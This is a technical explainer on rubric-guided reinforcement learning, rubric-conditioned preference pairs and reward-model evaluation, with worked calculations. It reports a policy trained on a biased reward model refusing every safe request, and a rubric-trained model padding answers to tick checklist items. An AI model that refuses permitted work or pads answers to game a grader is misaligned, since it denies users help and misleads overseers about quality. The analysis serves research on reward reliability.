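RuscaRL has a mathematical problem. GRPO makes several small updates from each batch of answers, so by the later updates the policy has changed since it wrote them. The algorithm corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token:

ratio = (probability of the token under the current policy) / (probability of the token when the policy wrote it).

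Suppose that, at some point in an answer about burns, the token that begins a sentence about seeing a doctor has probability 0.5 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.05 without it. Of 100 answers that the policy writes with the rubric, about 50 will continue with that token, compared with about 5 of 100 without it. The aim is to improve the answers the policy writes without the rubric, so the correct ratio at the first update is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. At that weight, the 50 answers count as 5, the number the policy would have produced without the rubric.

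RuscaRL instead calculates both probabilities without the rubric, as if the policy had written every answer unaided. The ratio becomes 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so all 50 answers receive full weight. The update is then closer to imitating the rubric-guided answers that scored well, and it no longer estimates how the unaided policy should change to score better on its own answers.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and tested two alternatives. Their version scores 56.4 on HealthBench, compared with 44.8 for the correct ratio and 45.7 for a ratio with the rubric in both probabilities. They attribute the correct ratio's low score to high variance, meaning a few tokens with extreme ratios can make the updates erratic. The correct ratio also gives the least weight to the tokens the rubric was meant to introduce. Both alternatives score below the 52.0 from never showing the rubric, so RuscaRL's advantage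 depends on an update that isn't a valid correction.

Mixing aided and unaided answers in one group can also lead GRPO to discourage the better unaided answers. Suppose two unaided answers score 0.3 and 0.5, and two aided ones score 0.8 and 0.9. If the group held only the unaided answers, the average would be 0.4, and GRPO would make the 0.5 answer more likely. In the mixed group the average is 0.625, so GRPO makes that answer less likely.

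### Showing only the criteria that the policy misses

Two other methods first let the policy try the question unaided. One is RGR-GRPO, from *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It applies mostly to questions with a known answer, in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. OpenAI's o3 writes a reference solution and then a rubric. Some criteria check facts, such as an intermediate result, and others check reasoning steps.

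The policy writes seven answers from the question alone, and a judge scores them. If the best one meets every criterion, the policy writes an eighth answer the same way. Otherwise, the policy receives the question, the best answer and the criteria that answer failed, and writes a revision. The revision joins the other seven answers in the same group, so it shifts the group average, but it is only one of eight. A weighting function limits the mismatch by giving more influence to tokens in the revision to which the policy assigns low probability.

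On twelve benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.6 before training, 53.7 with the rubric used only for scoring, and 55.8 with RGR-GRPO. The larger improvements in the paper's abstract, such as 7.0% for mathematics, are relative to the scores of a policy trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The policy saw only the question during the benchmark tests, which have fixed answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain RGR-GRPO's 2.1-point advantage over scoring alone. However, Bi and colleagues report the best of each method's saved checkpoints, which tends to inflate all the results.

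If the policy also revises answers that were already perfect, the average falls to 53.8 and nearly all the advantage disappears. Without the weighting function, the average is 54.5. Two rival methods that mix in outside help averaged well below scoring alone, at 50.5 with o3's own solutions and 50.6 with critiques based on the correct answer.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, keep the aided answers out of the group altogether. The policy first writes eight answers unaided, and a judge marks every criterion in each. The method then ranks the criteria by

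priority = weight × number of answers that failed the criterion.

Suppose seven of eight answers about burns omit the signs that a burn needs a doctor, a criterion worth 4 points. Its priority is 7 × 4 = 28. The warning against ice and butter, worth 3 points, has a priority of 24 if all eight answers omit it. Cool running water is worth 5 points, but its priority is only 5 if one answer omits it. The method adds up to five of the highest-priority criteria to the question, and the policy then writes eight more answers.

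A judge scores these new answers against the whole rubric, since fixing one fault can introduce another. Only answers that beat the average of the unaided eight go forward. RISE-RL then removes the criteria from the prompt and trains the policy to imitate these answers, using a separate loss. The strength of the imitation depends on p, the probability that the unaided policy gives to each token:

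strength = 0.1 / (p + 0.1).

A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a strength of 0.67, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1. The correct importance ratio would have reduced the first token's influence, but this formula gives more weight to such unlikely tokens. RISE-RL is explicitly a form of imitation, so it doesn't need to treat the answers as if the policy had written them unaided. In the two runs that Hou and colleagues describe in detail, the extra answers stop after 60 to 80 steps and ordinary training continues.

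They trained a separate policy for each subject on *RubricHub*'s questions and rubrics, and tested on eight benchmarks with no criteria in the prompt. Creative Writing v3 uses a judge to score stories.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average of 8 tests | Qwen3-14B, average of 8 tests | Qwen3-14B, Creative Writing v3 | Qwen3-14B, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 57.1 | 64.9 | 73.5 |
| Rubric used only for scoring | 56.2 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
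| RuscaRL | 48.2 | 58.9 | 42.8 | 77.4 |
| RISE-RL | 57.5 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 81.6 |

RISE-RL gains 1.3 points over scoring alone on the smaller model and 3.3 on the larger. The gain on MedQA is encouraging because no judge scores that test. Part of the advantage comes from extra computation, though. In the writing runs on the smaller model, RISE-RL averaged 59.4 and scoring alone 57.1. Scoring alone reached 58.2 when Hou and colleagues trained with it for about as many hours as RISE-RL took, which closes nearly half the gap. They also repeated each test three times on the same trained model, which measures variation between tests but not between training runs.

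The choice of criteria seems to matter. On two science tests, five randomly chosen criteria gave an average score of 59.5, compared with 63.1 for the priority formula and 61.1 for scoring alone. The exact order is uncertain because most of that difference comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which the same model's score varies by about 2 points between runs. The evidence on when to stop showing the criteria is clearer. On the health tests, removing them between steps 20 and 100 always gave an average of at least 72.0, compared with 70.9 for never showing them. Showing them until the end averaged 71.1, and did worse on HealthBench than never showing them.

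The table also shows RuscaRL doing far worse than scoring alone. On Creative Writing v3, it leaves the larger model 22 points below its starting score. Its average reward dropped sharply after about 100 of 500 steps, when the criteria were removed from the prompt. Some drop is inevitable because any policy scores lower without the rubric in the prompt, but here the reward never returned to its earlier level.

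This contradicts the results of Zhou and colleagues, who report that a version of Qwen3-4B scored 49.6 on their HealthBench questions with scoring alone and 56.5 with RuscaRL. For a closely related model, Hou and colleagues found 52.0 with scoring alone and 43.5 with RuscaRL. Hou and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but both teams include researchers from the carmaker Li Auto, so unfamiliarity with RuscaRL is unlikely to explain the difference. The rubrics are a more likely explanation, since HealthBench's average about 11 criteria and *RubricHub*'s medical and writing rubrics average more than 30. A prompt with 30 criteria may produce answers very unlike anything the policy would write without them. Hou and colleagues also kept RuscaRL's original training settings, but used a different set for both RISE-RL and scoring alone. RuscaRL may work well with short expert rubrics and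 badly with long generated ones, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

### Learning from a copy that can read the rubric

Rezaei and colleagues avoid the sampling mismatch in another way. In Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation (RGSD), the policy always answers without being given the rubric. The method starts with two copies of one model. The student is trained and is given only the question, while the teacher is given both the question and the rubric, and its weights stay fixed.

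The student writes one answer. The teacher then reads it and, at every token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. At the point where an answer about burns might turn to doctors, the student may give that continuation 0.05 and the teacher 0.5. The method measures the gap with a clipped form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Without the clipping, it is

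JSD = ½ KL(S ‖ M) + ½ KL(T ‖ M), where M = ½ (S + T),

and S and T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. If all other continuations count as a single alternative, the divergence here is 0.14. It falls to 0 when the two agree.

This is context distillation with the rubric as the context, applied to answers the student has written to the same kind of prompt that users will send. Training needs no judge, and the student gets a correction at each token, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. But the teacher can only correct how the student continues an answer it has already begun. If the opening is wrong, the student isn't trained on the better answer that the teacher would have written from the start.

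Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO that used the rubric only for scoring, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their main tests didn't include RuscaRL or RISE-RL. Across four models, RGSD raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on the medical tests and 4.9 on the science tests, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Almost all of these results come from single training runs, and the researchers treat differences below 1 point as ties. Individual results vary more. On HealthBench, for example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 3.4 points from GRPO and nothing from RGSD. GRPO can also outperform RGSD when it has a stronger judge.

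RGSD's clearest advantage is that it needed no judge calls. GRPO needed about a million over five passes through 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers to each question. With Qwen-2.5-7B, RGSD also reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's.

Models keep only a small part of the rubric's benefit when it is removed from the prompt. Including the rubric raised scores by 31 to 46 points on *RubricHub*'s questions. After training, the students gained 2.4 to 11.9 points without it on held-back questions from the same source. The two comparisons start from different baseline scores, so they don't give an exact share. General habits can carry over to a new question, but specific demands, such as a warning against ice, can't if nothing in the prompt indicates that they apply.

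### When the criteria show in the answer

A model that can read a rubric may refer to it in its answer. An answer that opens with "To meet the requirement about doctors" would confuse the person with the burn, and a policy trained on such answers might learn to mention requirements that nobody gave it. RuscaRL therefore instructs the policy not to mention the criteria, and adds that revealing them "would be considered cheating and is strictly prohibited". RGSD gives its teacher a similar instruction. RISE-RL's five prompt templates contain no such ban and introduce the criteria as ordinary advice, with wording such as "please pay attention to the following aspects".

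An instruction like this isn't always enough for reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. Rezaei and colleagues warn that the teacher's reasoning may still contain hints of particular criteria, which would teach the student to reason about a list it can't see. They therefore compute the loss only on the final answer, which improved the Qwen3 models' scores by 2 to 4 points. Deliberative alignment instead trains on reasoning that cites the safety rules. Recalling these rules is helpful because they still apply when the model is in use, unlike a rubric written for a single question.

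It is harder to stop a model from imitating the criteria than from mentioning them. Zhou and colleagues show two answers to a HealthBench question from someone who vomits whenever they eat. The model's answer scored 0.29 before RuscaRL training and a perfect 1.00 after it. One criterion, worth 6 points, asks for a range of possible causes and gives examples, including a stomach virus, migraines and medications. The trained model's answer never mentions a rubric, but it looks as if someone wrote it to cover a list. It lists gastroenteritis, which it explains as a viral or bacterial stomach infection, and three lines later lists "stomach virus" as another cause.

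One example can't show how common this padding is, and the trained answer is better in other ways, such as asking about accompanying symptoms. But neither a ban on mentioning the criteria nor a judge that checks only whether each item is present prevents such padding. It could do more damage where developers use rubric-guided answers as the preferred answers in preference pairs, because a reward model might then learn to recognise the style of answers written to satisfy a list of criteria.

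## How are preference pairs built from criteria, and why should their labels be cleaner?

Most preference pairs start with two answers, which a person or a judge labels afterwards. To label by construction, a developer first decides which answer should win, then has a model write answers to fit. This avoids errors from comparing the answers. But the model can fail to follow its instructions, and answers written this way differ from those a policy writes by itself.

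"Rubric-conditioned" here describes how a model wrote the answers, not how anyone scored them. The criteria are mostly broad aspects of quality, such as harmlessness or completeness, rather than 30-item rubrics for single questions. The reward model trained on the pairs usually doesn't see the criteria.

### Writing first and judging afterwards

The standard unconditioned method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the approach behind the judging half of Constitutional AI. A model answers a question twice from the same prompt, and a judge, which may have criteria, picks the better answer. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses RLAIF as a baseline on questions about Wikipedia passages. The judge reads a guideline on relevance, factuality and completeness, and compares the answers on each aspect before giving an overall verdict.

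Two answers from the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the judge's choice close to arbitrary. In an example from *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), someone wants help ruining another person's reputation, and both sampled answers go along with the plan. The judge, an early open model called LLaMA-7B, gave one of them a 57.7% chance of being better. Even that margin was wider than in about 60% of the pairs.

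West-of-N makes the answers in a pair differ more without giving the model that writes them any criteria. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the model writes a pool of answers to one question, an existing reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair. This widens the gap in quality, but it also selects for the reward model's mistakes, because an answer can score highest by being good or by being overrated. If the reward model's errors vary as much as the answers' true quality does, about half of the measured gap between the top and bottom answers will be error. The new reward model is then trained on those errors too.

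### What label noise costs

Suppose that 90% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B. With enough pairs like this one, a Bradley-Terry reward model will set the gap between the two scores to the log-odds of that preference, ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Now suppose that a faulty judge reverses some share of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

0.90 × (1 − reversed share) + 0.10 × (reversed share).

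| Labels reversed | Share of labels favouring A | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 8% | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Even with 30% of the labels reversed, answer A still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. It would therefore take at least four times as many labels with 30% noise as with 8% noise to establish which answer people prefer.

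Noise also compresses large reward gaps more than small ones. If everyone prefers A, the true gap has no upper limit, but with 30% of the labels reversed, the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. A dangerous answer about burns would then score 0.85 below a good one, not much more than the learned gap of 0.66 for an answer that one person in ten prefers to the good one. During reinforcement learning, smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

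This assumes that the reversals are random. If the judge is biased towards long answers, most of its mistakes will occur when the better answer is shorter. If it reverses 60% of the labels in those cases, the share favouring A drops to 0.42 and the learned gap to −0.32, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. More labels from the same judge would only make that wrong ranking more certain.

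### Writing the answers to fit the label

The simplest way to label a pair by how it was built uses no criteria. Shen and colleagues mention ALMoST, which gives the same question to a strong model and a weak one and assumes that the strong model's answer is better. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn to recognise the strong model's style.

Reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), Yang and colleagues' method, avoids this by giving one model two prompts, one that encourages a quality and one that discourages it. The answer to the encouraging prompt is the winner. For the burn question, the prompts might be identical except that one asks for "safe advice" and the other for "unsafe advice". The wording should differ as little as possible, because any other difference could make the answers differ in other ways too. Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of short phrases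 for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines, and applied them to about 40,000 conversations for each task.

The pair of answers from the conversation about ruining someone's reputation is easy to label. The answer to the encouraging prompt calls it a bad idea and warns of serious consequences for the person. The answer to the discouraging prompt tells the user to go ahead, "even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim".

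Yang and colleagues checked the labels in bulk by training a separate reward model on human preferences and measuring how often its judgments matched the labels.

| Model that wrote the answers | Harmlessness, RLAIF | Harmlessness, RLCD | Helpfulness, RLAIF | Helpfulness, RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 44% | 54% | 56% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B | 46% | 60% | 66% | 74% |

RLCD's labels agree more often in every column, but 54% is barely better than a coin toss. The checking model makes mistakes too, which hides some of the labels' accuracy. If its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, then

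agreement = (labels correct × checker correct) + (labels wrong × checker wrong).

If we assume the checker is right 75% of the time, it would agree with even perfect labels only 75% of the time. Its 74% agreement with RLCD's helpfulness labels at the larger size would then mean that 98% of those labels were correct, and its 66% agreement with RLAIF's would mean that 82% were. On harmlessness at the smaller size, though, only 58% of RLCD's labels would be correct, and those labels would not be clean under any plausible assumption about the checker's accuracy.

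Yang and colleagues also had a judge relabel RLCD's answers, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the answers. When LLaMA-7B both wrote and judged the answers, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With LLaMA-30B, the range was 36% to 55%, and the relabelled data did clearly better on story outlines. The smaller model could write bad answers on request more reliably than it could recognise them, while the larger model could recognise them almost as reliably as it could write them. Both models date from early 2023 and are weak by current standards, so RLCD's advantage over a good judge today may be small.

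In RMBoost, from Shen and colleagues, a model first answers the question. The developer then picks a label for the second answer, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and gives the model the question, the first answer and a guideline that names several aspects of quality. To produce a worse answer, the model chooses a few of those aspects and writes an answer that is worse on them. In one example, it makes a summary of a Reddit post worse in coverage and accuracy. Because the prompt includes the first answer, RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD.

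Shen and colleagues argue that judges make many of their mistakes when they have to weigh several aspects at once, but that models are good at making an answer better or worse on a named aspect. In the burn example from the start, Answer A listed the signs that need a doctor but didn't warn against ice, while Answer B warned against ice but told the reader to pop blisters. A judge choosing between them has to decide how much each item matters, but doesn't have to when comparing Answer A with a copy that leaves out the signs that need a doctor.

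### Setting a level or a list of faults

A model can also be given a rubric and a task and asked for an answer that would get a particular score. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) does this with targets such as a "low score" or an "extremely high score". Its rubrics describe writing styles. One rewards fragmented, illogical prose, so a high score means the answer closely matches the style, not that it is better in general.

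The same model then compresses each combination of rubric and score into an instruction of two or three sentences. Every pair of answers appears in the training data twice, once with the instruction for a high score, where the high-scoring answer is preferred, and once with the instruction for a low score, where the label is reversed. The 900 resulting examples are used to train a policy by direct preference optimisation, so there is no separate reward model. A reward model could learn from the same data only if its input also included the instruction, which would be rubric-conditioned scoring.

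Gallego checked whether the writers hit their targets, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge and scores out of 100.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 80.1 | 71.0 |
| Rubric, aiming for a low score | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| Rubric, aiming for an extremely high score | 96.3 | 97.9 |

These 2025 models follow such instructions far better than LLaMA-7B did. But the figures are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers didn't follow their instructions. A judge that read the same rubric rated how well the answers fit it, and people might not prefer the answers that fit best.

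OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses more specific criteria. It breaks the policy for handling unsafe requests into propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". Rules then sort combinations of propositions into ranks. When the model should refuse, a short apology with a clear refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and compliance ranks last.

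Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to specification for each of about 6,700 requests. When the correct response is a refusal, the four are one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer that contains the forbidden content. They used a model trained only to be helpful, since one with safety training might refuse to write the forbidden content. If the two faulty refusals rank equally, the four answers give five labelled pairs.

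Graders then check whether each answer has the intended traits, and the model tries again if one doesn't. The largest grader was right on about 93.6% of propositions the researchers had labelled by hand, and the smallest on only 43.8%. So even here the choice of pairs depends partly on a judge, whose mistakes can get into the data.

These pairs don't train an ordinary reward model either. They set the weights of a small formula with about 20 inputs, mostly the grader's probabilities for the propositions, and developers add its result to the score from an existing reward model. The weights come from lowering

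loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer),

which reaches 0 once the better answer is at least 1 point ahead. With so few weights to set, Mu and colleagues found that about 300 requests for each type of response were enough. The formula also has little room to learn length or tone, because it receives only the propositions and the ranks built from them.

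### Changing one thing at a time

Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling) aims for preference pairs that differ in a single respect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal attributes, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones, which only tend to accompany good answers in the training data. Factuality is causal, while length and formatting are usually spurious. A language model reads a question with its existing answers and lists the causal attributes for that question. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible.

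Suppose the existing answer to the burn question is "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. Get medical help if it is bigger than your hand, or if the skin looks white or charred." The attribute is advice on when to get help, and the instruction is to remove that advice and change nothing else. The rewritten answer is "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes." The original is labeled the better answer because the pair was built so that only the original meets the criterion. Anyone who accepts the criterion will agree with the label, and the reason for the label is known, unlike with an ordinary pair.

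Even this pair differs in two respects, though, because the original has 28 words and the rewritten answer has 10. To stop the reward model from learning such differences, Crome adds pairs with a tie as the label. It takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. If the question is how to renew a passport, both answers about burns are useless, and the longer one deserves no more credit than the shorter. For a tied pair with a score gap of d, the loss is

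loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two responses' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. The reward model trains on the original, rewritten and tied pairs together.

The ties don't fully solve the problem. A reward model could satisfy every example in the burn case by ignoring length when an answer is off topic, yet still reward length when the answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties on relevant answers, rewriting the worse answer of a pair to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. This addresses the gap directly, but the tie is correct only if the two answers are equally good, and a rewrite rarely achieves that exactly. They acknowledge that perfectly isolating one attribute is hard and that imperfect rewrites add noise.

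Their filter may concentrate that noise. After verifying the new pairs, they keep only those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, since training on the others would improve it little. The consistency filter in *OpenRubrics* does the opposite and drops the pairs that a model gets wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new pairs still have reversed labels after verification, and that the ordinary reward model confidently picks the truly better answer 80% of the time. It agrees with 760 of the 950 correct labels, so the filter keeps the other 190. It disagrees with 40 of the 50 reversed labels, so the filter keeps those 40 pairs too. Label noise rises from 5% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but any model that usually picks the better answer will disagree with most reversed labels, so the filter will keep most mislabelled pairs as if they were hard ones.

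### Clean labels or familiar answers

All of these methods produce cleaner labels but introduce distribution shift, because the reward model learns from answers that a model wrote to be plainly good or plainly bad.

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to show the trade-off. The true quality of answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An RLAIF judge scores each answer at its true quality plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. RLCD's prompts produce answers whose quality follows two bell curves with averages 3 apart, and the label depends only on which prompt produced each answer. A pair is close if the two qualities differ by at most 0.2. The 75%, 52.8% and 57.4% below come from the paper, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions. The last row adds a judge whose error is a quarter as large.

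| Source of the label | Labels correct | Pairs that are close | Close pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF judge | 75% | 11% | 52.8% |
| RLCD prompts | 98% | 1% | 57.4% |
| RLAIF judge with a quarter of the error | 92% | 11% | 61% |

RLCD's labels are much cleaner overall and slightly cleaner on close pairs, but it produces only about a tenth as many close pairs. The better judge labels close pairs more accurately than RLCD does and has far more of them to label. This fits the results with LLaMA-30B, where relabelling no longer hurt. Yang and colleagues suggest using prompts that contrast less for stronger models, and even deliberately making the two answers closer when a reliable judge is available.

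Shen and colleagues analyse the same trade with a re-weighting factor, β. In the ideal process, a model writes both answers from the question alone and careful people supply the label. For any labelled pair,

β = (probability that the method produces it) / (probability that the ideal process produces it).

Training on the method's data is the same as training on ideal data in which each labelled pair counts β times. The correct value of β is 1, so a β of 10 gives each pair ten times the influence it should have.

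Let x be the question, y₁ and y₂ the answers, l the label and I the instruction to the writer. P* marks the judgment of careful people. The ideal process produces a labelled pair with probability

P(x) · P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x) · P*(l | x, y₁, y₂),

and RMBoost, which picks the label before writing the second answer, with probability

P(x) · P(y₁ | x) · P(l) · P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I).

Dividing the second expression by the first gives

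β = [P(l) / P*(l | x, y₁, y₂)] × [P(y₂ | x, y₁, l, I) / P(y₂ | x)].

The left-hand fraction concerns the label. The right-hand one is the distribution shift: how much likelier the instruction made this particular answer.

Shen and colleagues then cancel the left-hand fraction, reasoning that both of its terms become uniform if a developer adds a copy of each pair with the answers and the label swapped. Adding these copies does make P(l), the overall frequency of a label, equal to one half. But it doesn't make P*(l | x, y₁, y₂) uniform, because that term is the share of people who agree with the label on this pair, and changing the order of the answers doesn't change which one people prefer.

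The shortened formula gives a perfect β of 1 for every pair even when the writer ignores its instruction and just answers the question again. The second answer is then equally probable with or without the instruction, so the right-hand fraction is 1. But about half the labels are wrong, because the developer chose them in advance and the writer ignored them. In the full formula, β is 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 if 95% of people agree with a label, and 0.5/0.05 = 10 if the writer failed and only 5% agree. The mislabelled pair therefore has 19 times the weight of the correct one.

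For RLAIF, the paper keeps the label term and rightly warns that it becomes enormous on mislabelled pairs. It drops the same term for RLCD and RMBoost, so the derivation assumes their labels are clean and can't be evidence that they are. If the term is restored, β equals 1 when the writer behaves as if it sampled ordinary answers and kept only those that people would rank as instructed. That is a sensible target, but a writer can miss it by either ignoring the instruction or overdoing it.

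Shen and colleagues also estimated β on real data and found a median closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. If they used the shortened formula, as the derivation suggests, this is evidence about how natural the answers are, not about the labels. RMBoost's values also had a wider range, which they take as a sign of diversity, but by their own reasoning a pair with a β far from 1 biases the training. The derivation also treats the first answer as an ordinary one, whereas in the experiment on Wikipedia questions the prompt for that answer also contained the guideline and a human-written reference answer.

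An optional check gives better evidence about RMBoost's labels. Shen and colleagues have an RLAIF judge compare the finished pairs, and they drop those where it doesn't confirm the intended order. The check removed about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and less than 5% of RLCD's. Some of the 25% may be ties, which the judge's prompt for the Wikipedia questions allows. Ignoring ties, the agreement formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of the share of RMBoost's labels that were wrong before the check. It is about 8% if the judge is right 80% of the time, and about 19% if the judge is right 90% of the time.

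RLCD's pairs may pass more often because their good and bad answers are further apart. RMBoost's edited answers resemble the originals, which makes them harder both to write correctly and to judge. Shen and colleagues suggest instead that RLCD's pairs pass more often because RLCD changes only one aspect at a time. This is less likely, because their RLCD prompts for the Wikipedia questions list the same three aspects as the RMBoost prompts. If the larger difference between answers is the reason, RLCD's low rejection rate shows that its pairs are easy, and RMBoost's rejected pairs probably include some of the most useful ones for training a reward model.

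The amount of shift also depends on which fault the writer introduces. Suppose 80% of a policy's ordinary answers about burns omit when to get medical help. If an instruction to omit it raises that to 95%, such answers become only 1.2 times as common. If 1% of ordinary answers advise popping blisters and an instruction raises that to 50%, they become 50 times as common. A developer who wants clean labels with little shift should therefore ask for faults that are already common in the policy's answers, although these change as the policy trains.

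### What the reward model may learn instead

A reward model can learn the wrong reason for a correct label. In the pair about medical help, the better answer was also 18 words longer. Suppose that after training, the better answer scores 2 points higher, 1 for the medical advice and 1 for the extra length. An answer without the advice but 36 words longer than the better one would then gain 2 points for length, lose 1 for the missing advice, and score 1 point higher overall. If every worse answer in the data was made by deleting something, the longer answer is always the better one, so no pair in the data corrects this error.

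RLCD's matching prompts don't prevent the problem, because "helpful" and "unhelpful" still lead to answers of different lengths. On one dataset, Shen and colleagues found that the winning answer was typically the longer one for both RLCD and RMBoost, though RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in human-labelled data. The RLCD policy that Yang and colleagues trained with LLaMA-7B data also gave longer answers, averaging 118 tokens on helpfulness prompts, compared with 35 for the RLAIF policy. They point out that longer answers may be more helpful, and 35 tokens is very short for advice. The averages don't show how much of the extra length is useful.

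A reward model can learn tone just as easily, though tone is harder to measure. A model told to give harmful advice may write more recklessly than most real answers do, as in the line about having no justification. A reward model could then learn to penalise the reckless tone but fail to penalise the same bad advice when the tone is calm and professional. For example, "gently drain any blisters with a clean needle" is bad advice that sounds careful, and a policy is much more likely to write it than an openly careless version.

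One remedy is to vary the surface feature separately from the criterion. For length, the writer could make some of the worse answers longer than the better ones, for instance by adding the advice about blisters instead of deleting the advice about doctors. Gallego's reversed pairs balance the data more thoroughly. Each answer is preferred once and rejected once, so no feature of an answer can predict the label without the instruction. Reversed pairs don't work for a reward model that sees only the question and the answers, because for that model one of the two labels would be wrong.

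Mu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on a dataset that lacked this balance. They had asked human annotators for varied answers to safe and unsafe requests, with ratings. Refusals often won on unsafe requests, where they were the right response. They should also have lost on safe requests, but only a third of those requests had a refusal among their answers. Refusals therefore won three times as often as they lost, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The policy trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation, even though the safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set.

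Mu and colleagues fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, so that the reward model's training data also included comparisons in which a refusal was the worse answer. They don't attribute the problem to wrong labels.

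## How can one tell that one reward signal is more reliable than another?

A reward signal is reliable if it gives higher scores to better answers, including those a policy writes late in training. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no complete record of which answers are better. Researchers instead compare the signal with people's choices, test it on a benchmark, use it to pick the best of several answers, or train a policy on it and see whether the policy improves. These tests can give conflicting results.

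### Agreement with people

The simplest test measures a reward model's accuracy on human-labelled preference pairs that were not in its training data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, and random guessing would score 50%.

Mistakes in people's labels make good reward models look more alike than they are. If 75% of the labels are right, the agreement formula used earlier for RLCD's labels implies that a perfect reward model would agree with 75% of them and one that is right 90% of the time would agree with 70%, so a 10-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 5. The formula assumes that the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. If a reward model shares the labellers' bias toward long answers, it can agree with the labels more often than a better model does.

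*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with 62.7% of the votes, and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, agreed with 65.2%. On a benchmark with more objective answers, Gemini scored higher, 92.0% to 87.9%. The votes probably reflect taste as well as quality.

### Benchmarks with known answers

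That benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
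| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several other answers are equally correct |

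The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. In Ties, a reward model also has to separate right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates the right answers from each other.

Published scores aren't always comparable. Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers into three pairs, and Qwen3-8B judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the same model choose among all four answers, and it was right 57.0% of the time. The two figures are consistent, because a model with an 82.7% chance of judging each pair correctly would get three independent pairs right with probability 0.827³ ≈ 0.57.

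*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can ignore style. It uses 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and for open-ended chat the researchers had it insert factual errors into good ones. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy that said "entanglement" instead. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

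Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. "Easy" accuracy covers the three where the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" the three where the styles match, and "hard" the three where the wrong answer is more elaborate. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the reward models, 70.1%, but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. It scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard.

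### Picking the best of several answers

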